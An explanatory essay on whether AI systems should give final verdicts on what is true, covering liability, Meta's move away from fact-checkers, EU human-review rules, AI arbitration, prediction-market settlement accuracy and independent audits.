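Whoever controls an AI with the final say on what is true also controls its verdicts. xAI's changes to Grok's instructions showed how quickly a company can alter a chatbot's answers, and governments can pressure companies. People would have more reason to seek control of such an AI than of any chatbot today, because its verdicts would be binding.

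In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues propose standards for what AI systems may say. An AI would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. One kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would judge challenged statements. Evans and colleagues expect large benefits, including less fraud and better public debate, because people would have good reason to believe what AI systems told them.

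They also warn that politicians could appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that decides what is true. Later decisions would follow the early ones as precedents, and new AI systems might learn from systems that the body had already approved. A biased verdict could therefore last for decades without anyone defending it.

To reduce this risk, the paper suggests that the body base its judgments on outside evidence instead of precedent, and revise them when the evidence changes. AI systems should remain free to disagree with the body, as long as they say that they disagree. The paper also favours having several bodies, which makes it harder for one group to control them all but more likely that some group controls at least one. These suggestions amount to a case against a final arbiter, even though the paper argues for strict standards.

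Another problem is that an AI can't answer for what it does. If a human fact-checker makes a careless mistake, an editor can demand an explanation, print a correction or dismiss them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that scientists need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that they can trust only those who have to answer for what they do.

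A law could make the company that runs an AI pay for the harm done by its wrong verdicts, as manufacturers pay for faulty products. This would work well where the harm is clear, such as a lost bet or a false accusation against a named person. It would work less well for a wrong verdict on a public question, which may mislead millions of people slightly and give none of them a reason to sue.

### What higher accuracy would change

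Greater accuracy would answer the everyday complaint that AI gets too much wrong. It would do less about the other objections:

| Objection | If the AI made far fewer errors |
|---|---|
| Some claims have no single verdict | No change, because there is no right answer for it to find more often |
| Nobody could find its mistakes | There would be fewer to find, but people would also look less |
| Everyone would be wrong together | This would happen less often but affect just as many people |
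| Its owner would control the verdicts | The AI would be worth more to anyone who wanted to misuse it |
| Nobody would be accountable | Fewer people would need a remedy, but they would still lack one |

An AI that was right 99.9% of the time and gave a million verdicts a day would still be wrong 1,000 times a day. If people stopped checking its verdicts because it was so rarely wrong, its mistakes would also be harder to correct than those of a less accurate AI.

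Accuracy does affect how useful an appeal is. As in the example of the 1,000 claims, an appeal reduces errors only if most of the decisions it reverses were wrong. If an AI became much more accurate than its reviewers, random second-guessing would add errors, so reviewers should reverse a verdict only when they have new evidence or can point to a specific mistake.

### Meta's break with fact-checkers

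Social networks have long been reluctant to decide what is true. The Straits Times notes that companies such as Meta and YouTube have said they don't want to be "the arbiters of truth" for the internet. From 2016, Meta gave the task to independent fact-checking organisations. They couldn't remove posts, but when they rated one false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. The person who posted it could ask the fact-checkers to reconsider.

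In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would end this programme in the United States. He said that the experts' own biases had influenced what they checked and how, and that the programme had restricted too much legitimate political speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they had created.

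The announcement gave no figures for how often the fact-checkers had been wrong. One-sided ratings wouldn't prove bias, since ratings by ordinary people show the same partisan pattern. But the complaint about which claims get checked has some basis, because fact-checking organisations choose very different ones.

Much of Meta's other moderation was automatic, and Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Meta decided to use automatic detection mainly for illegal content and serious violations, and to wait for users to report the rest.

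Meta replaced the fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, which gives nobody the final say but leaves many false posts without a verdict. However, CJR describes research in which posts on X with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes. Martin Saveski, who worked on the study, says notes limit a post's spread more when they appear earlier.

AI companies can't step back as easily, because a chatbot has to respond when a user asks whether a claim is true. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI and used to work at Meta, expects AI companies to care more about accuracy than social networks do, because businesses pay for their models and expect correct answers. That is plausible for the questions businesses ask, but a company that uses a chatbot to read contracts may not care what it says about elections.

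### The right to human review in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets software make the first decision about a post but not the final one. The Council of the EU's text requires a platform that removes a post or shows it to fewer people to give the user its reasons and say whether it used automated means. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, "and not solely on the basis of automated means".

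A user who loses can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The user pays little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The decision isn't binding, and the user can go to court at any stage.

Article 20 applies only when a platform removes or hides content, suspends an account or stops a user from earning money, on the grounds that the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. It doesn't cover a chatbot's answer or a label that calls a post false without reducing its visibility. Small companies are mostly exempt.

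The wording of Article 20 could also allow weak supervision. An employee who approves the software's decisions all day, spending a few seconds on each, might technically comply. Reviewers need enough time and information to correct mistakes, and the article sets no minimum for either.

### AI in arbitration

In arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, two parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, which a court will usually enforce. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it.

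A human has the final say in cases handled by the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the AI first summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. The AI then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

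The parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The association says the arbitrator is responsible for catching errors, but it doesn't report how often arbitrators depart from the draft. If they almost never do, the AI may be very good or the arbitrators may be relying on it too much. Only a comparison with arbitrators who hadn't seen the draft could show which.

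In the association's early tests, cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It projects a larger time saving for typical small cases. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports an expected 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of over 40% at the midpoints. The association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) plan to extend the system to other industries and larger claims.

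Other companies want to replace human arbitrators entirely. Fortuna Arbitration says Arbitrus.ai, a system it launched in February 2025, can do this. According to the company, the system will cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000 and give a decision within 72 hours (LawNext, 2025).

It is unclear whether American courts would enforce an AI arbitrator's decision. In *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), David L. Evans argues that they couldn't, even if both parties had agreed to it. The Federal Arbitration Act dates from 1925, when "arbitrator" meant a person. It lets a court set aside an award for corruption, fraud, evident partiality or misconduct, and Evans argues that only a human can be guilty of these. If an AI invented evidence, the loser would then have no ground to challenge the award.

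Evans compares such an agreement to a coin toss, which settles a dispute only as long as both sides accept the result. He thinks Congress could change the law, and that a new law should require informed consent, explanations and real court review.

This is one author's argument, and no court has adopted it. The act also tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which supports the other side. The gap Evans describes is narrower for plain factual mistakes, because courts don't usually set aside a human arbitrator's award for those either. Someone who chooses arbitration has already given up most of the right to appeal, so the accuracy of the first decision matters more than it does in court.

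### AI in prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody then has to decide whether it happened, and large sums can depend on the answer. These markets are a useful test of AI as a judge of facts because the questions are recent and the losers have a strong reason to object.

The two largest prediction markets settle questions differently. At Kalshi, employees check the outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee considers unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. The proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. If someone does, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer, which takes another two to four days.

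Kota's 1,189 questions came from Kalshi, and the reference answers were Kalshi's own decisions. He found that the AI models were much more reliable when all three agreed with high confidence. His percentages give these approximate totals:

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed with high confidence | 559 | 12 | 2% |
| All other questions | 630 | 185 | 29% |

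Kota proposes that a market settle the first group automatically and send the second to people. This would save almost half of the work, and people would still review 185 of the 197 errors. The other 12 would need a separate appeal process, because nothing in the models' output indicated a mistake.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. It was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for cryptocurrency and company news. Earlier tests by Chainlink, which supplies data to financial software, found a similar pattern. Kota reports that Chainlink's single-model system correctly answered 99.7% of sports questions and about 84% to 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test on 1,660 outcomes from markets with more than $100,000 in trading. Chainlink sells such systems, so independent tests would be more convincing.

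Wen and colleagues studied harder cases, the 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and that later got a final answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with that answer on 89.6% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0% and GPT-4o on 78.4%. The researchers asked the models to use only information from before the decision, but a model that searches the web could have found later reports of the result.

These figures measure how well an AI predicts the decision, not how well it finds the truth. In the best-known case, people traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the final answer was no. Some of the losers complained that a few large token owners had too much influence, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. An AI that had answered yes would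 count as wrong in this kind of test.

It would help to identify questions that will be disputed in advance and leave them to people, but Wen and colleagues found that AI can't reliably do this from the wording. On an equal mix of disputed and undisputed questions, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that most disputes come from later events and conflicting reports, not from badly written rules.

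Better models wouldn't solve every problem, because somebody can tamper with the sources they rely on. The venture capital firm a16z crypto, which has a financial interest in this field, describes a prediction market on who controlled territory in Ukraine. The market's rules named a particular online map as the source, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. If so, an AI that read the map perfectly would still have given the wrong answer.

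The law firm Steptoe expects some people who lose on prediction markets to go to regulators or join class actions, and American Banker's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* reports that users have already sued Polymarket. A market that calls its decisions final may therefore still have to defend them in court.

### Why appeals need outside audits

Appeals can correct only the errors that somebody notices and cares enough to contest. People who lose money on a bet or have a post removed will often complain, but someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to appeal.

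Audits can find these errors because the auditor chooses which verdicts to check. In Kota's results, 12 of the 559 confident, unanimous answers were wrong. An auditor who checked 125 of the 559 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't take a fee that depends on the result. If the report isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or explain why it won't. These audits check whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether its AI gives true answers.

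Audits of chatbots' accuracy are still voluntary, and outsiders without access to the systems do most of them. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement that independent auditors should have such access and shouldn't be embedded in the companies. Full Fact agrees, and has published its own questions and reference answers so that others can check its scoring. Auditors with access could also sample the pages a chatbot found but didn't use.

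### Questions that an AI could settle

A final automated verdict is easiest to defend when everyone accepts the method, the evidence is complete and anyone can repeat the check. Arithmetic meets all three conditions. If a politician says that 450,000 is more than half of 916,000, software can show conclusively that the claim is false, and an appeal would only repeat the calculation. An ordinary calculator program should do the calculation, since a language model can make mistakes in arithmetic.

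An AI could also have the final say on facts that can be looked up in an official record, such as who won a match, how a member of parliament voted or what unemployment rate the statistics office published for March. The verdict should name the record and the date, because offices revise their figures. It should also claim no more than the record shows. For example, the AI could settle whether the office reported 4.1%, but not whether that figure is the best measure of unemployment.

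Even here, the AI has to find the right record and read it correctly, and the record has to be hard to tamper with, which the edited map of Ukraine was not. When money or someone's reputation is at stake, it is safer to give anyone who spots a mistake time to challenge the verdict before it becomes final, as Polymarket does.

Most claims that people argue about don't meet these conditions. The evidence may still be coming in, as it was during the first hours of the Israel–Iran war, or the verdict may depend on which period or definition is used. An AI can advise on those claims. It can also make a first decision if delay would do more harm than a temporary mistake, as long as a person with the time and evidence to disagree can overturn it.
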